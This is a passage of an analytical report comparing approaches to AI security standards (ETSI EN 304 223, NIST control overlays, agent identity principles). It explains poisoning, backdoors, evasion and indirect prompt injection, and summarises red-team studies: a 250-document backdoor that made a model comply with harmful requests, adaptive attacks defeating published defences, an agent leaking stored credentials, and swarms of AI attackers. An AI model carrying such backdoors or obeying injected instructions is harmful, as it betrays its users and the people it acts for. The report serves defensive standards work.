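Large organisations have most of the influence over drafts. *AI Security Standards* (Cadzow, 2025) lists the actors in AI standardisation as standards bodies, governments and "big actors" such as Meta, Microsoft and Apple. The list is one line on a slide by the chair of ETSI's committee, not a register of members, but it omits consumer groups and small companies. These groups have less of the staff time and technical knowledge that drafting requires.

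Anyone could respond to the consultation, a survey of 28 closed and 22 open questions, most of them optional. But the replies came from a narrow group. About 39 of the 123 responses came from individuals. Based on the UK government's percentages, about 17 of these people were cyber security or IT professionals and 8 were academics, leaving perhaps 14 from all other backgrounds. Of the 72 organisations that gave a location, about five (7%) were in Europe outside the UK, so the rest of Europe had little part in the stage when the text was easiest to change.

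In defence of the process, the government pointed out that many responses came from trade associations, each of which represented many members. A weakness of the 80% figure is that it counts each association's response once, however many companies are behind it. The government chose ETSI because industry has "a key role" there, and because ETSI usually develops standards quickly and publishes them for free, which helps small companies. Industry didn't get everything it wanted, though. techUK (2024) reported that most of the members who contributed to its response saw no need for a new national code, and the government published one anyway.

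ETSI can also open its drafts to outsiders sooner. Its draft standard *Cybersecurity requirements for firewalls, intrusion detection and/or prevention systems* (2026) says that the group responsible held public consultations "at a much earlier stage than it is usual". That group works on standards for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, so its consultations don't show that ETSI did the same for EN 304 223.

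In 2025, the European Ombudsman opened a case on how the European Commission ensures transparency and inclusiveness in adopting harmonised AI standards (cited in Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026, *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*). ETSI's EN 304 223 isn't a harmonised AI standard. The Commission didn't invite ETSI to work on its request for AI Act standards, according to Cadzow, and Estonia's catalogue entry for EN 304 223 lists no directive or regulation. Weak representation matters less while a standard is voluntary, but a government could later make it compulsory, as Australia did with ETSI's standard for smart devices.

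The UK government set the standard's scope before it consulted anyone, so wider participation alone would not have brought every threat into the standard. *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* covers risks to AI, and leaves safety and "the cyber security risks that stem from AI" to other work. An attack by one AI system on another is both kinds of risk, so this distinction doesn't establish whether the standard should cover it. Many respondents asked for principles on ethics, bias or safety, which the government rejected as out of scope. It pointed to the AI Safety Institute, a government body that studies, among other things, whether AI systems could act autonomously and evade human oversight.

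Respondents could still raise AI attackers under a question about additional cyber security risks, "such as those linked to Frontier AI" (the most capable models). Of the 99 who answered, 46% said there were additional risks, and those linked to frontier AI were among the most frequent themes. The government replied that its risk assessment already covered many of the risks raised and that quite a few others were out of scope. It didn't list them, so readers can't tell from its response whether anyone asked for protection against AI attackers.

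## The view that existing security controls should be extended to AI

The UK Code and EN 304 223 are separate documents for AI. The alternative is to add to the security controls that organisations already apply to all their computers where AI needs more. A control is a safeguard, such as a log of who opened a file or a rule about who may open it.

Part of the case for this view is that an AI system is software on a computer, and attackers can break into it as they would any other software. Even data poisoning often begins with an ordinary break-in. An attacker can use a stolen password on a server that holds a model just as on one that holds payroll records, and the same defences work for both. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes the security of AI systems as "closely intertwined" with that of the infrastructure they run on. In the webinar slides *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control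 Overlays for Securing AI*, Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) expect the controls for AI to "largely be similar" to those for any software. Vassilev is also the first author of NIST's classification of machine-learning attacks, so he evidently doesn't think every new kind of attack needs a new kind of control.

Organisations also have staff who can run the existing controls and auditors who can check them. NIST's general catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, has a companion guide for assessors, but ETSI's equivalent guide for EN 304 223 was unfinished in January 2026. US procurement rules already require federal contractors to implement SP 800-53, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*. A contractor that runs a separate programme for AI would pay for some of the same work twice, and each team might assume the other was securing the server.

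The claim that AI runs on ordinary computers is less true of the largest systems. In a 2026 draft analysis of AI data centres, SP 800-239, NIST warns that the scale of AI workloads opens routes of attack that traditional frameworks may not fully address, Mondaq reports. But most organisations that use AI don't run such a data centre.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, took a similar view in June 2023. In *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI*, Polemi and Praça (2023) recommended treating AI security as "an additional effort to existing practices". They regarded an AI system as one of an organisation's many IT assets and arranged the practices in three layers. An energy company that uses AI to monitor smart meters would first secure the networks and servers that host the system, using ordinary risk management and standards such as ISO/IEC 27001. It would then address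 threats specific to AI, such as poisoned data, and finally the requirements of the energy sector.

ENISA's framework was in some ways broader than EN 304 223. Polemi and Praça included bias and unfairness among the threats in the AI layer. Their list of threats to any computer system included accidental ones, which can come from "legitimate components" as well as from human error. An agent that deletes the wrong files with its operator's permission would arguably fit this description, so conventional security covers more than intruders. ENISA meant the framework as a stopgap, because the AI Act was still a proposal and its standards were unlikely to be ready in time. The framework sets out which kinds of practice a company should combine, but doesn't explain how to adapt a particular control to a particular part of an AI system. NIST's control overlays are an attempt to do that.

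### From the catalogue to an overlay

Suppose an employer uses a model to screen job applications, an example from NIST. The employer starts from SP 800-53, in which each control has a code and a general description. Least privilege is AC-06, and scanning for vulnerabilities is RA-05. Some controls have blanks, called parameters, that the employer fills in, such as how often to scan.

No system needs every control in the catalogue. The employer therefore rates how much harm a security failure in its screening system could cause, and starts with the baseline, NIST's ready-made selection of controls for that rating. If the rating is "moderate", the baseline includes both AC-06 and RA-05.

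The employer then tailors the baseline to the system. It can remove a control that doesn't apply, fill in the parameters, substitute another safeguard where the usual one won't work, or add instructions for its staff. Thousands of employers with similar systems would make many of the same changes, so it makes sense for somebody to do the work once and publish the result, which is called an overlay. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as fully specified sets of controls, enhancements and guidance that result from tailoring a baseline. Anyone can write one for a technology, an industry or a type of mission. NIST's own AI overlays are voluntary for the organisations they address.

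NIST writes the AI overlays by taking each attack in its classification of machine-learning attacks and looking for controls in SP 800-53 that would prevent or limit it. It separates the controls that an organisation with the moderate baseline should already have, and tailors the selected controls to the use of AI. Pillitteri and Vassilev give an example, which they label notional, in which the attack is model poisoning, the deliberate corruption of a model. They match it with eleven controls, including least privilege, integrity checks on software, input validation and supply chain controls, none of which is specific to AI.

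The last step is to look for parts of the system that need an existing control but don't have it. For example, an employer may check its web server for unauthorised changes every night but never have thought to check the file that contains the model.

NIST takes its list of attacks from machine-learning research and its list of measures from general computer security. People who want to extend existing controls can accept that machine-learning attacks are new and serious. They disagree with advocates of a specialised standard mainly about how many new measures these attacks require.

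### NIST's overlay project

NIST proposed the project in a concept paper on 14 August 2025, with five use cases. In January 2026 NIST (2026) set out a plan for an overview, IR 8605, and four further volumes:

| Use case | Example or purpose | Planned volume |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive AI | A model screens job applications or predicts when a machine will fail | IR 8605A |
| Generative AI | Employees use a language model to summarise documents or analyse data | IR 8605B |
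| AI developers | Developers match SP 800-53 controls to NIST's advice on protecting models and managing their misuse | IR 8605C |
| A single AI agent | A system plans and carries out tasks with limited supervision | IR 8605D |
| Several AI agents | Agents coordinate their actions to carry out a task | IR 8605D |

The work is behind schedule. In 2025 NIST aimed to publish its first draft for comment early in the fiscal year that began that October. By January 2026 it had an annotated outline of the overview and the predictive AI volume, and it planned full drafts of both by the fiscal year's third quarter, which ended in June. NIST's project page, updated on 20 October 2026, still listed nothing newer than the January outline. The update renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS, and the page is now titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. NIST plans to complete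 the series in 2027 if it has the resources. It plans to publish the volume on agents last, so companies that already use agents will wait longest for advice on them.

The outline gives some idea of how much NIST expects to change. NIST left the requirement unchanged in all eleven controls it worked through, five of which are already in the moderate baseline. It set a parameter in one, RA-05, where it suggests scanning when the system is deployed, after significant changes to the model, and at intervals that depend on the risk. Otherwise it changed only the discussion, the explanatory text that accompanies a control. NIST also listed nearly fifty further candidates from the catalogue, ranging from automatic voltage controls to differential privacy, which adds random noise to protect the individuals in a dataset.

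This supports the view that the existing catalogue covers much of what AI systems need. But NIST chose the eleven examples to show reviewers what an overlay would look like, and it invited suggestions for controls that SP 800-53 lacks. Predictive AI is also the easiest of the five cases to secure with conventional controls, because a model that only returns a score can't send an email or delete a file.

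The overlays will also help some organisations more than others. NIST assumes that the reader has a security programme and has implemented the moderate baseline, although it has promised to revisit this assumption. A large bank has probably done both, but a ten-person company that has built an AI product may not have, and would then need to implement the general controls before the overlay was much use. EN 304 223 requires less at the start because ETSI wrote it as a minimum for everyone.

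### One control worked through

Least privilege limits access rights "to only what is necessary for a specific task", according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper exploring identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. In an office, for example, a recruiter can open job applications but not the payroll.

In the AI version of AC-06, NIST asks the organisation to work out the minimum access for "users, services, models, and pipelines". A pipeline is the chain of programs that prepares data and trains the model. NIST suggests that the training pipeline, the service that runs the model and the software that monitors it should each have a unique identity. Each identity should have access only to particular datasets, model files and computing resources, and its rights should change as the system moves from training to use.

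The employer could let the training pipeline read past applications but not alter them, and let the screening service load the model but not overwrite it. An intruder who took over the screening service could then see applications and perhaps copy the model, but couldn't retrain it. If all three parts shared one account, as could easily happen in a hurried project, the intruder would have the permissions of all three.

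Some people need the same access that an attacker would want. In NIST's recruitment example, the employer updates the model after interviews and hires. A dishonest recruiter could poison the model by recording false outcomes, and least privilege wouldn't stop her because recording outcomes is her job. An applicant can also submit an application designed to mislead the model without breaking into anything. Other controls on NIST's list, such as records of where data came from and validation of inputs, are relevant, but they have to distinguish false records from true ones, which is harder than checking a permission.

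AC-06 also depends on knowing what a system's task requires, which is easy for a model that reads an application and returns a score but harder for an agent that has to organise a conference and may turn out halfway through to need the finance system. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* how to establish least privilege for an agent when its actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Their concept paper began NIST's other main effort to extend existing controls.

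### Identity for AI agents

The concept paper came from the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, a part of NIST that demonstrates security methods using commercial products. It proposes applying three established practices to agents, namely identification (establishing which agent is acting), authentication (verifying that identity) and authorisation (deciding what the agent may do). Booth and colleagues focus on agents inside an organisation and leave external agents from untrusted sources to possible later work, so the project doesn't deal directly with an AI attacker from outside.

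NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of 27 August 2026, sets out the reasoning. Most of the problems it describes are decades old. Employees share their passwords with agents, and nobody can tell from the logs whether the employee or the agent transferred money. Developers give agents API keys that stay valid for months and work for anyone who finds them. Agents also run on an employee's computer under the employee's account, with access to everything the employee can reach.

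Remedies for these problems already exist. An organisation can give an agent its own identity, as it already does for programs on its servers, and link that identity to the person the agent works for. OAuth 2.0, a standard for delegating access, lets a user give a program limited rights without sharing a password. An organisation can also issue credentials that expire quickly and are useless to a thief who lacks a matching cryptographic key. None of these measures depends on how intelligent the agent is, which is a strong argument for extending existing controls to AI.

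In the post, NIST also warns against relying on people to approve an agent's actions. Criminals sometimes flood an employee's phone with login requests until the employee accepts one to make them stop. NIST expects an agent that often asks for approval to wear users down in the same way, though unintentionally, until they click "allow" without reading. It sees less of a solution for consumers, because a shop does not control its customers' agents and may not be able to tell an agent from a person if the customer has shared a password with the agent.

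In October 2026 NIST followed this with ten principles in Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. More than 600 responses to the concept paper helped shape them, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. The principles treat each agent as an accountable identity that can be traced to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved when the stakes rise. The agent shouldn't be able to alter the record of its actions. Its permissions should also be separate from its decisions, so that if a model decides to delete a database, a different program can block the deletion.

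Extending existing controls to agents also means inventing some new ones, because NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. One gap appears when an agent passes work to another agent, which passes it to a third. The authority should shrink at each step, so that the third agent can do only what its part of the work requires. NIST mentions the Transaction Tokens specification as one attempt to carry information about this authority along the chain, but such work is still in progress. NIST plans demonstrations and eventually a practice guide. The demonstrations will start with software development, according to FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*.

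### A program that takes orders from its data

The main objection to this view is that access controls rely on programs not following instructions in the data they read. A payroll program with permission to make payments will make the ones its programmers intended. An AI agent, however, is open to indirect prompt injection, so it may follow instructions in an email it was only supposed to summarise.

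Ordinary programs can also confuse data with commands. In an SQL injection attack, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and a badly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent this because database commands have a fixed grammar, which lets software separate them from data. In its outline for predictive AI, NIST suggests similarly screening a model's inputs for system commands. That is reasonable for a model that predicts when a machine will fail, but a language model takes its instructions in ordinary prose, where "send this to the accounts department" may be an order in one message and a harmless quotation in another.

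An agent that obeys a hidden instruction acts under its own valid identity and uses permissions it really has. Security specialists call such a program a confused deputy, because an attacker uses its authority. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* quotes a May 2026 warning from six national cyber agencies that the resulting audit logs can "appear legitimate and delay detection". A reader commenting on NIST's post objected that permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission".

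Even if all of this is true, defenders of conventional controls can reply that it is still worth limiting what an agent can reach. SC Media's *Phishing the agent* points out that an agent can't leak a password nobody gave it. In one Okta test the article describes, researchers asked an agent to fill in a form for a fictitious business, and it entered all its stored passwords, API keys and other credentials in a visible field without being told to. Okta sells identity management, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but the argument doesn't depend on its tests. A limit enforced outside the model works the same way whether an attacker deceived the agent or the agent made a mistake.

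Limiting an agent's permissions prevents more damage in some jobs than in others. Suppose a web page instructs an agent to email a customer database to a stranger. If the agent's task gives it access only to a folder that doesn't contain the database, a separate program refuses the request. Biometric Update reports that NIST would combine several tenets against a confused deputy (a program tricked into misusing its permissions), including limited delegation, least privilege and access decisions that follow fixed rules. But an email assistant has to read messages from strangers, look at private correspondence and send replies, and those three permissions are enough to leak the correspondence. Removing any of them would make the assistant safer but leave it unable to do its job.

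NIST concedes that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation could gain more access by exploiting a vulnerability or finding forgotten credentials. This is partly an argument for conventional security, since the remedy is to fix the vulnerability and delete the credentials. It also means that a company can't rely on an agent's permissions alone if the rest of its network is poorly secured.

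Many companies don't seem to have applied the familiar controls to agents yet. In a 2026 survey by the security vendor Kiteworks, 63% of organisations couldn't enforce limits on the purposes their agents acted for, and 60% couldn't quickly stop a misbehaving agent, according to Zuplo. Both companies sell products in this area, so the exact figures deserve some caution. If they are even roughly right, the advantage of starting from controls that organisations already have is smaller for agents than for servers, because a control can be in the catalogue, or even in use on the server, without being applied to the agent.

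## The view that standards should concentrate on attacks specific to machine learning

An email assistant can leak its owner's correspondence even when every access control around it works as designed. People who want AI standards to concentrate on machine-learning attacks point to failures of this kind. General standards already deal with stolen passwords and unpatched servers, so an AI standard that repeated them would mostly waste its readers' time. On this view, an AI standard should cover what the general standards miss.

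Security staff seem to need help with these attacks. David C, a technical director at the NCSC, reports in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that many people with experience in web security misunderstand prompt injection because they assume it works like SQL injection. A web developer who assumes this will look for a complete fix, since SQL injection has one, and may trust a product that claims to provide it. Lawmakers have also singled out machine-learning attacks, for example in Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act.

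A specialised standard only works for organisations that also follow a general one, though. A small company that adopted only the specialised standard could check its training data for poisoning and still protect the server holding that data with an easily guessed password.

### Three documents about machine-learning attacks

ETSI's problem statement, TR 104 221, applies this view most strictly. ETSI limits the clauses on the machine-learning lifecycle to challenges specific to machine learning, and a note explains that they leave out those that all hardware and software share. The clauses describe problems of integrity in collecting and preparing data, and problems of confidentiality, integrity and availability in training and deployment. For two of the eight phases, model design and software build, ETSI found no security challenges specific to machine learning and only advises readers to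 consider the generic ones. A standard that followed the note would therefore contain nothing on those two phases. The rest of the problem statement is broader, with clauses on bias, ethics and the misuse of AI.

Lists of attacks also go out of date. ETSI's document has headings for poisoning, input attacks and evasion, backdoors, and reverse engineering, but none for prompt injection. ETSI published it in January 2025 as an update to a document from December 2020. David C dates the term "prompt injection" to 2022, so the headings are probably older than the attack.

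NIST has revised its classification of machine-learning attacks more often. After the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues published a draft of the next one, SP 2400-102, on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December. They classify attacks by type of machine learning, lifecycle stage, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on agentic systems, and the draft has a new index for them. This new focus could spread to other standards that borrow NIST's terms but don't yet mention agents.

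The third document is ISO/IEC 27090, which two international standards organisations issued jointly on 14 October 2026, after a final draft in June (ISO/IEC, 2026). It addresses threats specific to AI systems and is meant for organisations of any size that develop or use such systems. According to its scope, it aims to "provide information" about the consequences of these threats and to describe how to detect and mitigate them.

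ETSI's problem statement and NIST's classification set no requirements, and ISO/IEC 27090 appears from its scope to be a guide. EN 304 223 does set requirements, but it also covers conventional threats. This may be a coincidence, or it may be because it is hard to write a requirement against an attack that nobody can reliably stop.

### How the attacks work

A conventional vulnerability is usually a mistake in a program. The developer corrects the faulty code and sends out a patch, which stops the attack on every computer that installs it. Attacks on machine learning exploit what a model has learned, or the fact that it learns, so there may be no faulty code to correct.

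In a poisoning attack on the hospital's tumour model, an attacker adds or alters training scans. The model learns from the false examples as it does from the true ones. It may then become less accurate in general, or wrong about one kind of tumour, which harms its integrity. ETSI also lists poisoning as a threat to availability, presumably because a model that gives wrong results no longer provides the service.

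Poisoning can also create a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a particular mark on a scan. ETSI points out that a backdoor requires the attacker to act twice, once during training and once when the model is in use, whereas ordinary poisoning requires only the first step. Normal tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor because the testers don't know the trigger. If the hospital finds and deletes the false scans, it still has to retrain the model or train it further on clean data, because the model has already learned from them.

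Evasion happens after training, and the attacker needs no access to the training data. The model has learned a boundary between "tumour" and "healthy" from a limited number of scans, and the boundary isn't exactly where a doctor would draw it. An attacker looks for a small change that moves a scan across the boundary, perhaps one too slight for a person to notice. This also harms integrity. The developer can move the boundary by adding the misleading scans to the training data, but the new boundary will have errors elsewhere. In principle, the developer can prove mathematically that a model behaves correctly for a whole range of inputs, but ETSI warns that this is often intractable because there are so many possible inputs.

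Model extraction, the copying of a model through its answers, breaches the model's confidentiality. The developer loses the advantage it paid for, and the attacker can practise evasion attacks on the copy unnoticed. Each of the attacker's questions may look like one from a paying customer. Query limits and less detailed answers slow the attacker down, but any service that answers questions reveals some of what its model has learned.

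Membership inference works because models tend to make more confident predictions on examples from their training data. Somebody who has a person's scan can submit it and judge from the response whether it was in that data. If the hospital trained the model only on cancer patients, the scan's presence there reveals the person's diagnosis. The developer can reduce this difference in confidence, for example by adding noise during training, but this usually makes the model less accurate.

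Indirect prompt injection can harm all three properties, depending on what the target can do. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in a CV, and the model follows it and approves the candidate. The damage is one unfair interview, but if the model can also send messages and delete files, a hidden instruction could cause it to leak or destroy the other applications.

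### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

Until recently, researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data to poison a model. Larger models train on more data, so an attacker would need more documents, and poisoning seemed to become less practical as models grew.

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns), and gave the larger models proportionately more text. Into this text they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents intended to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

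The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 in models of every size tested, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably worse text, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

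The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data during fine-tuning, when a developer adapts a trained model with a smaller dataset. In this experiment, the trigger led a model to comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The result hardly changed when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

They acknowledge that they didn't demonstrate a complete attack on a commercial product. Their largest model is small by current standards, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn. They also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that make a model helpful and safe. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

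Even so, the results should make drafters wary of setting limits as percentages. Suppose a standard allowed developers to take up to 0.1% of their training text from unverified sources. For the largest model in the study, that would be over 600 times as much text as the 250 documents contained. The records of public data that EN 304 223 requires won't reveal 250 bad documents among millions. They are more useful once somebody has identified a bad source.

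Souly and colleagues mention one advantage that the defender has against poisoning. The attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the developer can then inspect the data and the trained model. With prompt injection, the developer releases the system first, and attackers can then try as many inputs as they like.

### Why prompt injection may never have a complete fix

Web developers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, in which the database engine treats whatever a visitor types as data and never as an instruction.

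According to David C, a language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. It receives one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Developers can mark some of the text as data, or train the model to prioritize their own instructions. Both methods make attacks harder, but they add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be.

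He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that the designer should expect an attacker to trick it and should limit the damage. The worst case is the harm an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. He recommends, for example, that when a model reads text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An assistant reading a stranger's email then couldn't search private files, because the stranger can't. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that it may be a poor use for a language model.

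David C words his argument cautiously and applies it to current language models. Somebody may eventually design a model that does separate instructions from data. His argument also allows for large improvements, because a defence that occasionally fails can still be worth having. Even a complete fix only helps if people use it. He notes that people described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010 because so many websites had been built without protection.

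### What tests of the defences have found

Early tests of prompt injection used a fixed collection of attacks. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, presented evidence that such tests could be badly misleading. In its experiments, an agent worked in simulated offices and came across hidden instructions while doing legitimate tasks. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the most resistant models, and the strongest existing attack hijacked it 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the tasks to develop attacks for this model and tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

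CAISI also raised the average success rate for a set of five malicious tasks from 57% to 80% by trying each attack 25 times instead of once. The model tested is now long out of date, so these percentages are mainly of historical interest, but later researchers have found the same weakness in fixed tests.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, tested 12 published defences. The inventors of most of them had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences change the prompt, either to mark which text the model should trust or to repeat the user's request. Against these, a fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and the adapted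 attacks succeeded over 95% of the time. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 people. In the scenarios where they compared the contestants with an automated search, the contestants together succeeded every time and the search succeeded 69% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and in some tests the attacker received feedback that a real one might not get. These assumptions can change the result considerably. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested PIGuard, a program that looks for injected instructions. PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on one model, but 28% of attacks succeeded when the attacker could adapt and saw only whether each attempt had worked. When Nasr and colleagues let their attacker see PIGuard's confidence score, 71% succeeded. The two set-ups also differed in other ways, so the feedback may not explain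 the whole difference. A company advertising PIGuard could still truthfully cite the test with fixed attacks, in which none succeeded.

Newer models are harder to hijack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and didn't reveal it in its final answer to the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

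These much lower figures aren't directly comparable with the 81%, because they count every attempt, including the failures on the way to a working attack. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that contestants broke every model at least once and kept finding successful attacks at a roughly constant rate. A rate of 0.5% means one success in about 200 attempts, and sending 200 emails takes little effort. However, the contestants had an advantage over most real attackers because they could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for.

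By autumn 2026, attacks reused from the contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, asked whether this meant that the problem was solved. At Google DeepMind, they built an attacker out of 16 AI agents that worked in teams, shared notes and copied one another's best ideas. It had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt:

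| Model under attack | Attacker based on Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 attempts | Attacker based on Gemini 4 Argon, 150 attempts | Attacker based on Gemini 4 Argon, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
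| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon's 66% doesn't mean that a third of real attacks on it would succeed. A single success in 320 attempts counted as a failure, and Kurakin and colleagues had switched off the defences that Google runs outside its Gemini models. Their attacker also aimed at harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, such as logging somebody's blood pressure while the agent was booking a tutor. They chose these to test whether a model sticks to its user's instructions rather than whether it recognises danger. A model might recognise a harmful action and refuse it.

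Some defences limit what an agent can do instead of trying to recognise the attack. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences of various kinds on five models and found that some of these limits held up against an adaptive attacker. On one model, five defences stopped nearly all the fixed attacks, but only Progent, which limits the agent's actions, also stopped the adapted ones. Most of the ten either left the agent insecure or made it considerably less useful.

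Such limits work best when the user's request is precise. If a user asks an agent to pay a particular bill, a program can block any other payment. But if the user asks the agent to do whatever the latest email requires, the program can't distinguish a legitimate action from an injected one. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often on requests like the second, and they point out that people normally use agents to avoid spelling out every detail.

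### Outcome, process and test requirements

A standard can require an outcome (the system withstands an attack), a process (the developer takes certain steps) or a test (someone attacks the system and records the result). It can require any of these even when no reliable defence exists, but they achieve different things.

Provision 5.1.2-2 of EN 304 223 requires an outcome, that systems withstand "adversarial AI attacks", but no company can prove that it complies. As Nasr and colleagues explain, a test can show that a defence is broken but not that it is robust, since the next attacker may try something else. Every model in the table would fail a strict reading of the provision. On a lenient reading, a system complies if it withstands whatever the company's own testers tried, which favours companies with weak testers. However, an outcome requirement doesn't go out of date when attacks change,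 and a customer can refer to it after an incident.

Drafters could write a more realistic outcome that limits the damage an attack can do. A standard might require that an agent be unable to send customer records outside the company even after an attacker has hijacked it. A program outside the model can enforce this, and an assessor can check it by assuming that the attacker already controls the agent. But this is a conventional access control, of the kind that NIST's control overlays adapt to AI. The specialised view therefore relies heavily on conventional measures against prompt injection, although it was supposed to supplement them. The same approach does little against poisoning or evasion, because a diagnostic model that misses a tumour hasn't exceeded any permission.

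Most of EN 304 223 consists of process requirements, such as analysing threats and recording where data came from. An assessor can check that a company has carried them out. David C aligns his advice with the steps in TS 104 223, the earlier version of the same text. He wants developers to learn about prompt injection, design systems on the assumption that attackers can confuse the model, make attacks harder and watch for failed attempts. These steps reduce the risk, but a company could follow them all and still use a model that resists almost no attacks.

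ETSI accepts in provision 5.1.3-4 that some risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls, and recommends continuous monitoring. Accepting this risk is hard to reconcile with a requirement to withstand attacks, unless "withstand" means to limit the harm they do. It fits better with provision 5.1.3-2, which requires developers to tell system operators about threats they can't resolve. If David C is right, no developer can resolve prompt injection in a language model that reads outside text, so every developer of such a model would have to warn operators about it. The warning would be accurate, but it wouldn't help a hospital choose between two of these products.

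Test results could help with that choice. Under the strongest attack in the table, one model resisted in 66 scenarios and several others resisted in only one, which a buyer would want to know. ETSI wrote in the problem statement that standard methods of adversarial testing will be important for robust models.

The difficulty is specifying the attacker. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 73% of scenarios against an attacker based on the same model, and in 34% against a stronger one. When the stronger attacker could also learn from one scenario to the next, the figure fell to 5%. Provision 5.2.5-2 of EN 304 223 requires system operators to test before deployment but doesn't specify conditions like these, so a company can choose the ones that produce the best result.

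If a standard listed particular attacks, developers would train their models to resist those, and the test would soon measure little else. The organisers of the public contest deal with this problem by running new rounds with new scenarios. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between the last quarter of 2025 and August 2026. By contrast, ETSI and the national standards organisations took eight months just to turn the finished TS 104 223 into a European Standard. A standard could avoid the problem by specifying how to test and leaving someone else to choose the attacks and keep them up to date. It might require an attacker that adapts to the system, a stated number of attempts and a date on the result.

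Assessors would still need a strong attacker to test with. Kurakin and colleagues note that most researchers who build one don't release it, because criminals could use it too. The only openly available attacker they could reproduce broke 2 of 80 scenarios, even against an older model. Assessors could instead run contests for skilled human attackers, but the one in 2025 offered $40,000 in prizes, more than most small developers could spend on a single test.

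A pass mark would be harder still to justify in a baseline standard. A company might accept an agent that resists attacks in two thirds of scenarios if the agent only sorts newsletters, but not if it makes payments. CAISI recommends reporting results for each malicious task separately, because an average gives equal weight to sending a harmless email and running a malicious program. Requiring developers to report results this way would suit a baseline standard better than a pass mark, since each buyer could judge the results against its own use. EN 304 223 doesn't yet go that far, because it states only that developers "should" share their test results.

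## The view that AI attackers should be named in the scope

The attacker in Google DeepMind's 2026 tests of prompt injection was a team of 16 AI agents. A standard on machine-learning attacks would cover what the agents did, but it wouldn't need to mention that no person wrote their prompts. Some people argue that a standard should mention this, because they think a company that imagines every attacker as a person will misjudge how likely an attack is, how fast it will run and who might attempt it.

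### What an AI attacker changes

In its threat ontology, ETSI argues that AI makes attacks more likely. Criminals who attack indiscriminately can accept a low chance of success against each target because they try so many, and AI lets them try more. ETSI doesn't expect the impact of a single attack to change. A thief who copies a clinic's patient records does the same damage whether a person or a program found the way in. But a small clinic may have been safe mainly because its records weren't worth a week of a skilled intruder's time. If an AI system can do the work overnight for the price of some computing, the clinic becomes worth attacking even though its defences haven't changed.

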